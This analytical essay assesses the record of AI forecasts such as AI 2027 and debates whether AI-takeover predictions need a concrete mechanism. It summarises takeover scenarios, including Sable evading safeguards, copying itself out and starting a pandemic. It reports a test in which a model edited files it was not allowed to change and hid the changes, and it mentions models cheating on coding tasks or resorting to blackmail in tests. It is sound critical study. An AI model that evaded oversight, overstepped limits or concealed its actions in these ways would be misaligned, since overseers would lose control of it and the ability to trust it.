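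Lifland also explained why they hadn't chosen the most likely event at every point. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of getting through three years without it is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. A story made entirely of likely months would therefore probably be too uneventful. He thought they should perhaps have included more strange events, though critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

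He acknowledged which details were guesses. The authors made themselves choose specific aims for the AI, and he recalled giving those aims a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### How the authors graded themselves

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's early predictions with events. For each quantitative prediction, the group calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means that progress was half as fast as predicted. The average for 2025 was about 65%.

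Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group emphasised a lower figure, between 58% and 66%, which it got by averaging within each category first so that computing power wouldn't dominate.

The table gives some of the clearest results, including several from 2026.

| What the authors predicted | What happened |
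|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, up from 72%. | The best score was 74.5%. |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025. | OpenAI reached about $20 billion. |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. | OpenAI was worth that much in October. |
| Its rivals are 3–9 months behind. | The gap between the top American companies was 0–2 months. |
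| The leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. |
| China merges its AI projects and makes getting chips a priority in mid-2026. | There was no sign of this by August. |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind. | They were about seven months behind. |

The group also thought most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule. Some of these were easy to get right, and it admitted that several sentences about how companies train their models were already true when it published them.

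In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead repeated the exercise in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and got 70–90%, which Kokotajlo summarised as about 75%. Part of the rise may be because they dropped some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, where the scenario had been much too optimistic. Their biggest error was about public attention. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before.

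Kokotajlo uses the score to forecast as well as to grade. In the story, the leap to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, the 21 months become 32, which moves the start to the end of 2027. This correction is sensible if the forecast is wrong only about speed, but it assumes that events are following the story's path, which the group has to judge for itself. For example, the story's Chinese megaproject is missing, not just delayed, and a percentage doesn't capture that difference well.

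By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that reality had overtaken AI 2027 in one respect. Their main evidence, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Their forecasting model, updated less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive.

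In both earlier gradings, the boost that AI gives to AI research was well behind schedule. The group argued in a reply to a reader that this score was "arguably" too harsh, because it had overestimated the boost at the start of 2025 and so set the target too high. The November figure measures something slightly different, but I doubt this explains the whole reversal. Either progress sped up sharply in the autumn or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. The November estimate also covers only one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. I am cautious about treating a five-month lead as established.

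### Did outsiders agree?

The authors have an interest in a good grade, although they published their misses. An independent tracker run by a man in Hamburg who works on AI follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In spring 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. For the other 22, it was too early to say or the evidence was still emerging. On the tracker, predictions about security and government were running ahead of those about raw ability.

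The tracker is less independent than it sounds. Its owner started it because the scenario had strongly affected him and his friends dismissed it, and he partly checks his ratings against the authors' grading. He also had to decide what counts as a prediction, and if he includes things that nearly everyone expected, the total will look better.

FutureSearch, a company that helped with the original timelines but expected slower progress, provides a more useful check. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) says the scenario seemed far-fetched at the time and lists the parallels a year later. The best parallel concerns hacking. In the story, OpenBrain's AI becomes a good hacker because the training that teaches it to write code also teaches it to break code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, and that this ability came from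 general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *AI 2027* had predicted both the ability and its cause. Anthropic then restricted the model to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps a dangerous model to itself in the story.

Other parallels are looser. AI 2027 predicted that people who sympathised with AI safety would lose their positions inside the leading company in 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about limits on the use of its models. Both involve a government treating concern about safety as disloyalty, but the target, the method and the date are different. Whether this counts as a correct prediction depends on how sympathetic the reader is. FutureSearch acknowledged that it had no way to measure how many details of a story were right. Despite the striking list of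 parallels, it moved its forecast for AI that outperforms the best programmers by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

### The curve that reached infinity

AI 2027 came with technical appendices that made its dates look much more rigorous than an ordinary story's. In mid-2025 a computational physicist read the code behind its forecast of when AI could do the work of a company's best programmers, and concluded that the models didn't justify the precision of the graphs.

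The forecast used METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The model started at 15 minutes, with a first doubling after 4.5 months. In one version, which got about 40% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an unlimited number of doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

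Under the model, AI becomes able to complete tasks of any length, even a trillion years, less than four years after the start. The initial task length hardly affects this timing. If AI could only complete 15-nanosecond tasks at the start, the curve would still reach 15 minutes after 44 months and infinity about a month later.

The physicist accepted that a curve can be a good approximation for a while even if it eventually gives absurd answers. But he thought the authors had given little reason for choosing this curve, or for choosing 10%, and they had treated the 10% as certain. He showed that another accelerating curve fitted the past data just as well but predicted a time horizon of a few months by 2030, while the first predicted an infinite one. He also found that a graph the authors had shared widely as their prediction hadn't come from the model.

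Lifland checked the critique before it came out, agreed with some of it, and corrected parts of the appendix, though he still disagreed about method. He also accepted that the graph didn't represent the model. Progress in time horizons during 2025 was therefore either a clear miss or a hit, depending on which curve one takes to be the prediction. It was at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve on the graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that matched the story's dates.

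AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old models in December. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By August 2026 the group had added two other methods because, it wrote, time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Much as the physicist had said, nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the trend would accelerate.

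The authors' other answer is that the date never depended much on the models. Lifland told Filan that the timelines forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and that the authors didn't simply copy the results into the story. His own median for superhuman coding was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he allowed for mistakes in the model. This is a reasonable defence of the story, but it means the appendices supported the date less than many readers must have thought.

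I think the physicist was right about the models, but a bad argument for an early date isn't evidence for a late one. The more careful model of December 2025 put the date years later, and by November 2026 its makers thought it had been too slow. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. When a well-informed forecaster's median can move by two years within a few months, a scenario that names the month is much more precise than anyone's knowledge.

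### Scoring stories against vaguer forecasts

These errors are visible only because the forecasts gave numbers and dates. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but had to define it precisely before anyone could test it. Redwood Research gave the prediction, so defined, about a 6% chance of coming true. It also wanted Anthropic to make intermediate predictions. Without them, observers have to wait until the deadline to find out whether a forecast is going wrong, whereas AI 2027 made a benchmark prediction that proved wrong within months.

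Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* falls between the two. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued mainly from trends in computing power and algorithms, without a month-by-month story. A mid-2026 scorecard rated three of his eight main predictions on track: AI's ability at knowledge work, the growth in effective computing power, and the enormous investment. It rated four as open or too early to judge, and one as wrong.

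The one prediction the scorecard rated wrong was that freely available models would fade while American companies kept their best methods secret. Chinese developers were releasing such models only about three to six months behind the best. Aschenbrenner could reply that the very best models are still secret, and if that is all he meant, he was right. The scorecard's author used the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it. Guarding a secret for national security is much less useful if a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later. If Aschenbrenner had stated how large a gap he expected, there would be no dispute.

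But some forecasts were specific without telling a story. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, answered separate questions about 2025. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
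| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench and expected too much public concern, as AI 2027 did. They did much worse than AI 2027 on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But on benchmarks, there is no sign that anyone needed a story to forecast well a year ahead. People with similar views about AI wrote only a few lines and made similar forecasts, with some of the same mistakes.

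A story is more useful than a survey for finding questions. A survey can only score answers to questions its designers thought of, while Kokotajlo said that in 2021 he thought of some questions only when his story reached the point where they arose. He regards scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting, partly because a full story is bound to get many things wrong.

Most forecasts of AI in this period underestimated its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Todd (2026) compared how several groups' forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.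 In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, although he takes the 70–90% figure from its authors. It clearly did better than forecasts of slow progress. But nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress, so anyone who expected it to be very fast would have looked accurate, with or without a detailed scenario. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth yet, so the sceptics were wrong mainly about AI's capabilities.

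### The part nobody has tested

All the AI 2027 predictions graded so far come from before the scenario splits into two endings. The race ending, in which nearly everyone dies, and the slowdown ending, in which people keep control, share the same events in 2025 and 2026, so a correct revenue forecast for those years is not evidence for one ending over the other.

The record of 2025 and 2026 can still affect the overall probability of a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks progress as fast as in AI 2027 has a 20% chance, and that a takeover has a 30% chance if progress is that fast and a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall probability of a takeover is then 14%. If the record raises their probability of fast progress to 60%, the probability of a takeover rises to 22%. But the 30% hasn't changed, and people who disagree about takeover mostly disagree about that number.

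The takeover requires an AI to acquire aims that nobody intended, keep them hidden, sabotage the research that might reveal them and pass them on to its successors. People must also see the warning signs and continue anyway. Recent models offer a little evidence about the AI's behaviour. FutureSearch describes a test in which Mythos found a way to edit files it wasn't supposed to change, then hid the changes without being told to. This doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim, let alone one it could pass on.

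The authors also predicted that training AI to code would teach it to hack, which someone who knew little about AI would probably have missed. That is a reason to take them more seriously about how AI develops, but a weaker reason to trust them about what goals an AI far more capable than today's would have. They thought the goals they gave the AI in their story were probably wrong.

People who already expect an AI takeover and people who doubt it can both fairly cite the record of AI 2027. Those who expect one can point out that critics called the scenario science fiction and that much of its first 18 months then roughly came true. Those who doubt it can say that AI 2027 extrapolated a few trends well but got China and public opinion wrong, and that its takeover prediction hasn't yet been tested. The 2021 essay and AI 2027 are also not two independent successes, because Kokotajlo led both.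 To learn whether detail itself helps, researchers would need many scenarios written at the same time by people who disagree, and graded by someone else.

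## Can a prediction be credible without a mechanism?

Nobody can yet check the takeover in AI 2027 against events. Some of the people most confident that AI would defeat humanity don't expect any particular story about it to come true. They think they can predict the outcome without knowing how it would happen, and they usually explain this with an analogy to chess.

### The chess argument

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G, playing the former world champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky wasn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. For either player, he could only have guessed the move that looked best to him, but he would still have bet on Kasparov to win. He compared this to riding to the airport with a friend in an unfamiliar city, when a passenger can predict that the car will reach the airport without being able to predict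 any of the turns.

The argument goes like this:

1. The stronger player wants to win.
2. The stronger player is far better at finding moves that lead to a win.
3. The position leaves enough room for skill to decide the game.
4. So the stronger player will probably win, by one of a vast number of possible games, each of them very unlikely.
5. Anyone who could reliably say which moves the stronger player would make could play those moves too, and would be just as strong.

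Forecasters can use this argument to reply to people who demand a mechanism. If an AI were much better at strategy than any human, we would expect forecasters to be unable to say exactly how it would win, so their inability to do so is no reason to doubt their prediction. This is a kind of disjunctive argument, except that nobody has to list the possible routes to victory, because the AI's superior strategic ability supports all of them.

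Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They replace Kasparov with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, and then extend the point to the real world. They write that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it wants.

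But in chess everyone knows what the players want, and Yudkowsky's passenger also has to know that the friend means to go to the airport. Yudkowsky and Soares think the aims of a mature AI are practically impossible to predict, so they need a further premise that the chess argument doesn't support, which is that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and materials and with nobody able to interfere. If this premise is true, humanity loses no matter what the AI wants, but if it is false, an AI could be very good at getting what it wants and still leave people alone.

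The chess analogy also justifies less vagueness than it seems to. An amateur can't predict Stockfish's next move, but any club player can describe roughly how Stockfish beats people. It wins a pawn or a piece through tactics they overlooked, trades off most of the remaining pieces, and turns a pawn into a queen. Similarly, a forecaster can't be expected to know which security flaw an AI would exploit or in what month, but should be able to say something about how software could gain control of power stations and factories.

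### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares did write a story, three chapters long, in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, Sable mostly reasons in strings of numbers instead of English. It runs on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and does as much thinking as a person could in about fourteen thousand years.

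According to the summary in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), Sable then gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, runs the copy where nobody is watching, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. After that, it improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

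Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book's supplement that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you pick this setup?* they write that every detail is another chance to be wrong, and that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing but they had no room for them. They say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they write that Sable could have become superintelligent almost at once, but they slowed the story down because readers would have found a faster rise harder to believe. The ending is a partial exception to this disclaimer, since they call it their best guess at what is physically possible.

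So they deliberately wrote a story that was more believable than the future they expect. A critic who shows that Sable's plan would have failed at some point therefore hasn't refuted them, unless the same obstacle would also stop the other routes. For the same reason, a reader who found the story convincing hasn't learned much about how likely the outcome is.

Many reviewers paid more attention to the book's story than its authors might have liked. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called it "near-future sci-fi" and found the book's argument urgent but poorly developed, while The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it a "sci-fi parable". Transformer's *Book Review* found the core arguments fairly intuitive but the book disappointing. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers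 although they were much less certain of its main claim. Asterisk's reviewer didn't think that was good enough, because "Details matter". A rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agreed that details matter but argued that the review had handled them badly.

Kraus made the most useful criticism of the story by treating each obstacle Sable gets past as something people could strengthen. Developers could refuse to use an AI that reasons in a language they can't read. They could guard their models better, and laboratories could check the orders they receive. Cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful one writes. Several of these measures would hinder many routes besides Sable's.

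He also thought the world around Sable was implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules for AI, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. In the real world, by the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's own researchers were publicly warning that AI might kill everyone, and outside evaluators were examining the company's models. People would be much quicker to suspect a real Sable, though they might not stop it.

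### How much is the world like a chessboard?

One of the commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that we expect Kasparov to win because of his track record. Chess players have a very good measure of this, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. The formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million. No one has a rating for a superintelligence playing against human civilisation, and no one has seen a single game.

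Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In reply, titotal tested the comparison by playing the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces missing. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and won about half without two bishops. When it lacked only a rook, titotal lost about twenty games before getting a draw and needed another thirty to win one. He concluded that a big enough advantage in resources beats any advantage in intelligence, and that people would start with an enormous advantage in resources. He wrote that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile", and that a newly escaped AI would depend on people for electricity and computers.

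This shows that the cleverer side doesn't always win. However, Stockfish is a poor test of what cleverness can do from a bad position, because it picks its moves as if its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, it rates its position as losing, and its search does little to favor the traps an amateur would fall into.

Volunteers have since built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reported 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook against strong club players and masters. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, and every player who beat it had an accuracy score of at least 97%. Kaufman says a human now needs to be close to international master level to break even at blitz when Leela has no queen, so Titotal would almost certainly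 lose those games.

The result still depends on the handicap and the time limit. Kaufman estimated that strong players performed about 600 rating points better against Leela in slow games than in blitz. His *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes another challenge, in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed to score even half the points, but Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won 20–14.

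How many extra pieces make up for a given gap in skill is therefore a factual question, and the answer surprised lifelong chess players. Nobody knows how large an advantage in weapons would make up for a given gap in intelligence in a conflict between people and AI. Miles should therefore be less confident that intelligence would be enough, and titotal that missiles would be.

Chess also has fixed rules, which both players know. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. It matters whether the real world is more like the board or the room around it. Physics limits what any AI could do, however clever. A cell culture takes days to grow, and thinking can't replace some experiments. As Kraus put it, a moderately superhuman AI might still find it hard to invent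 self-replicating factories.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond that they expect a superintelligence to learn far more from existing data, to design things with a wide margin for error and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also argue that nobody knows all the rules of the real world either, so a superintelligence may find strategies that people didn't know were possible. This is true, and people in 1825 could not have imagined most of the weapons of 1945. But unknown rules could also block a plan that seemed workable, and a prediction that the superintelligence would win has to allow for both possibilities.

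Some replies don't depend on unknown science. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat us if there were enough of them, because they would soon rival humanity in numbers and resources. People would then lose the initial advantage that titotal compares to an extra queen. An AI also may not need to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish wrongly evaluates as winning, but it still beats human players.

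Kraus also thinks that by the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other capable AIs, and that many of them could help people contain it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those AIs on our side. This dispute is about whether people can control AI, and the chess analogy can't settle it.

### Hanson's demand

In a series of blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's way of predicting the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked forecasters to use concepts that had already worked on cases people could check, not to give a detailed story, because he thought it much too easy to invent new concepts for a future nobody has seen.

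His own concepts came mostly from the economics of growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every thousand years once they farmed, and every fifteen years after they industrialized. He was therefore willing to believe that AI could bring another enormous acceleration. But past innovation had consisted of many small improvements that spread from one group to another, so he doubted that a single AI in one laboratory would leave the rest of the world behind.

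Yudkowsky replied that all of this growth had come from human brains of much the same design. An AI that could improve its own design would be a new kind of cause, and we could learn little about it from old growth rates. If we rejected every new cause for lack of precedent, nobody could predict the first of anything. Physicists had good reason to expect an atomic bomb to work before anyone had exploded one. However, they could measure how uranium atoms split, and they had tested the pieces of the theory separately.

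We can apply Hanson's test to the idea behind the chess argument, that the more intelligent side wins. Humans do dominate chimpanzees, and European empires conquered many peoples who had weaker weapons, though disease and local allies often mattered as much as planning. But the most intelligent people in a country seldom run it, and better-equipped armies have lost long wars to determined opponents. The idea seems reliable when the gap in intelligence is huge and much less so when it is modest, so a forecaster who relies on it should say how large a gap they expect and how quickly it will open. People can now collect evidence on how quickly it will open, such as METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic. Hanson and Yudkowsky didn't have this sort of measurement in 2008.

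Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a harsher version of Hanson's complaint. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. They accept that nobody can produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they want the theory behind the prediction to have testable implications for today's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien drives in models that cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and blackmail are very human behaviors, and that millions of people use AI every day without seeing it plot to kill them.

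The bad behaviour is some evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the aims developers want, whether or not the aims look human. But Barnett and colleagues are right about friendly behaviour. If a theory predicts that a dangerous AI would act friendly until it was strong enough to win, friendliness can't count for much against it, and its supporters need to find some other observation that would.

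### Sketches

Philosophers have argued for decades about how much an incomplete explanation is worth. In 1942 Carl Hempel wrote that a full explanation of an event would derive it from general laws and the conditions at the time. Historians almost never manage this. They usually give an "explanation sketch", a vague indication of the relevant laws and conditions that still has to be filled out. Hempel accepted sketches as long as researchers could tell from them where to look. He contrasted them with pseudo-explanations, such as the claim that a nation won because of its historical destiny, which no research could fill out.

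"AI will take control because it is more intelligent" could be either. It is a sketch if "intelligent" means having testable abilities, such as planning over months or finding flaws in software. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares undermine their sketch by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. An economist can understand markets without directing them. If intelligence includes steering, a sufficiently intelligent AI gets its way by definition, much like the nation with a destiny. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this by using the definition to describe what companies are trying to build, but they then have to argue separately that the companies will succeed.

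In 1957 William Dray described a different kind of explanation, which only has to show how something was possible. In his example, a radio commentator says that a baseball player has caught a ball high up against a fence. Listeners who know the fence is twenty feet high can't see how he could have done it until they hear that he climbed a ladder to the scorer's platform. The ladder removes their reason for thinking the catch impossible, but doesn't show that it was likely. An explanation of this kind needs only enough detail to remove such a reason. Sable's story works best as an explanation of this kind. Someone who thinks a program can't hurt anyone without a body may change their mind on learning that it could pay people to do things, but they still don't know how likely that is.

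Carl Craver and other philosophers of biology distinguish a mechanism schema, which omits details its author could supply, from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps nobody can fill yet. Craver warned that authors often cover these gaps with "filler terms" such as "activate" or "encode", which sound like explanations but only name what a process must accomplish. "Stockfish wins material" is a schema, because anyone can see how in thousands of its chess games. "The AI outwits its monitors" is still largely a sketch, and "outwits" is a filler term.

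More detail doesn't always improve an explanation. Hilary Putnam gave the example of a square peg that won't go through a round hole. Someone could try to explain this by calculating the path of every atom in the peg, but it's better to say that the peg is rigid and too wide at the corners, because that explanation also covers pegs made of other materials. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that some of the best explanations work by showing why most details make no difference.

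Yudkowsky and Soares want their argument to be like Putnam's about the square peg and the round hole. In *Resources for Part II* they say that an outcome can be more predictable than the pathway because many paths lead to the same place. That can happen, but in Putnam's case we know that the pegs are rigid, and we can check that the material doesn't matter by trying a few different ones. A forecaster who says that the route doesn't matter should explain why the routes converge, for example because an AI that loses one source of computers can always find another. That explanation is also a mechanism, though a more abstract one than a story about a particular route.

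### Three claims without a mechanism

People who defend predictions made without a credible mechanism often mention Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He had a lot of evidence, including the matching coastlines and rocks of Africa and South America and fossils of the same extinct freshwater reptile on both sides of the Atlantic. But the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that the forces Wegener suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak to move a continent. Many geologists rejected the idea, and most accepted it only in the 1960s.

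Jeffreys was right about the forces, but he had refuted only one mechanism, and he was wrong to conclude that the continents hadn't moved. The British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a much better mechanism in the late 1920s, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but he didn't persuade many geologists either. Magnetic patterns in the sea floor later persuaded them by showing that new crust was spreading outwards, and they accepted this while still arguing about what drove it. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that the missing mechanism was never the main obstacle, since geologists had accepted the ice ages without knowing their cause.

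Ignaz Semmelweis had even better evidence. In the 1840s he worked in a Vienna maternity clinic where about 10% of mothers died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in a neighbouring clinic staffed by midwives. The doctors in his clinic also dissected corpses. In May 1847 he had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate fell from 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many doctors still didn't believe him. He blamed matter from the corpses, but he couldn't explain how such tiny traces could kill anyone, and germ theory came too late to help him. He also made it harder to persuade them by waiting until 1861 to publish a full account and insisting that the disease had only one cause.

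In the case of cold fusion, by contrast, the lack of a mechanism was a good reason for doubt. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Their evidence was that the jar gave off more heat than they could explain. Any known kind of fusion that produced that much heat would also have released enough neutrons to kill them, but they detected vastly fewer. They suggested that an unknown nuclear process was responsible. Physicists took the lack of a workable mechanism as a warning that something was wrong with the measurements, and when other laboratories tried the experiment, most found no extra heat.

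The cases differ partly in how good the other evidence was. Anyone could count the deaths in Vienna before and after the handwashing, while the heat in Utah was hard to measure and harder to reproduce. They also differ in how much the critics knew. Physicists in 1989 understood fusion very well, so they should have been able to explain how it was happening in the jar if it was. In 1926 hardly anyone knew what went on beneath the Earth's crust, so geologists could easily have failed to find the right force even though it existed.

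### What a failed search is worth

Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Suppose someone gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. Experts then look for a way it could happen and find none. If the danger isn't real, they would come back empty-handed 70% of the time. (The other 30% of the time they would find a route that looked workable but wasn't.) If the danger is real, suppose they would miss it only 10% of the time. The probability that the danger is real, given that the search failed, is then

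(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.01 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.6%

Now suppose the danger is the sort that experts would miss 60% of the time even if it were real. The same failure gives

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 8.7%

The search removes most of the worry in one case but hardly any in the other. The table also shows what someone should believe if the search finds a route that looks workable.

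| How often experts would miss a real danger | Belief before the search | Belief if they find nothing | Belief if they find a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 60% | 10% | 8.7% | 13% |

The chess argument in effect supports using the bottom row. If the AI's winning moves are ones no human would think of, experts will probably miss them, so whether experts can describe a way for the AI to win is little evidence either way. Someone who believes that people could never foresee how a superintelligence would win can't also treat a vivid account of its victory as strong evidence that it will win.

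Which row applies also depends on which step people are searching for. Security experts know a great deal about how intruders steal files and hide on other people's computers. If they tried hard and couldn't find a way for an AI to copy itself out of a well-guarded company, that would be a real reason to worry less. A biologist's failure to think of a new kind of weapon is much less reassuring, because the worry is about biology that nobody has discovered yet. The lack of a known mechanism also doesn't count as a failed search if nobody has looked for one. For a long time, critics mostly complained that AI pessimists had no mechanism, and researchers have only recently looked for one, in a few studies.

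The 10% has to be justified separately from this arithmetic. Wegener's fossils and Semmelweis's death rates would have been good reasons to believe their claims even if nobody had ever found the cause. For an AI takeover, the starting figure has to come from general arguments about the goals capable AI would have and from the behaviour of much weaker systems. A forecaster who has neither a mechanism nor evidence of this kind can't make up for it by pointing out that we can predict Kasparov will probably win without predicting his moves.

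## What happened when people asked how AI could take over or cause extinction?

Doubters have spent years asking people who expect AI to kill everyone how exactly it would do so. The pessimist usually offers a route, such as microscopic robots, and the doubter explains why it probably wouldn't work. The pessimist replies that this misses the point, because a superintelligence would find a better route, just as a grandmaster would find a better move. Then someone suggests another route and the argument repeats. Critics who are tired of this also complain that people can't guard against a route no one will name. If the likeliest ways for everyone to die are disease, starvation or war, people could start guarding against those.

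In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the story of how a training run would lead to his children's deaths had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. The same year, the investor Marc Andreessen called the pessimists' position unscientific and asked what its testable hypothesis was and what would show it to be false.

Aaronson and Andreessen asked for different things. A good enough story would fill the gaps Aaronson identified, but Andreessen would have nothing to test, since nobody can check a story about 2032 until then. An experiment in which a model lies to its developers would test one step for Andreessen but leave most of the gaps unfilled.

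Pessimists have several reasons for staying vague. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, and a reader who knows more than its author about a subject such as power grids will find a mistake and may reject the whole argument. Good stories also take a long time to write. Some researchers keep quiet because they don't want to give ideas to attackers, or to future AI models that learn from what people post online. This reason is respectable but also convenient, because an outsider can't tell whether a forecaster is hiding a dangerous idea or doesn't have one. Forecasters can still say publicly what kind of obstacle the AI would have to overcome, and share the details only with people who need them.

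### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND made the most literal attempt, in a report published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were sceptics. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would want to. They counted only the death of the whole species, not the collapse of civilisation.

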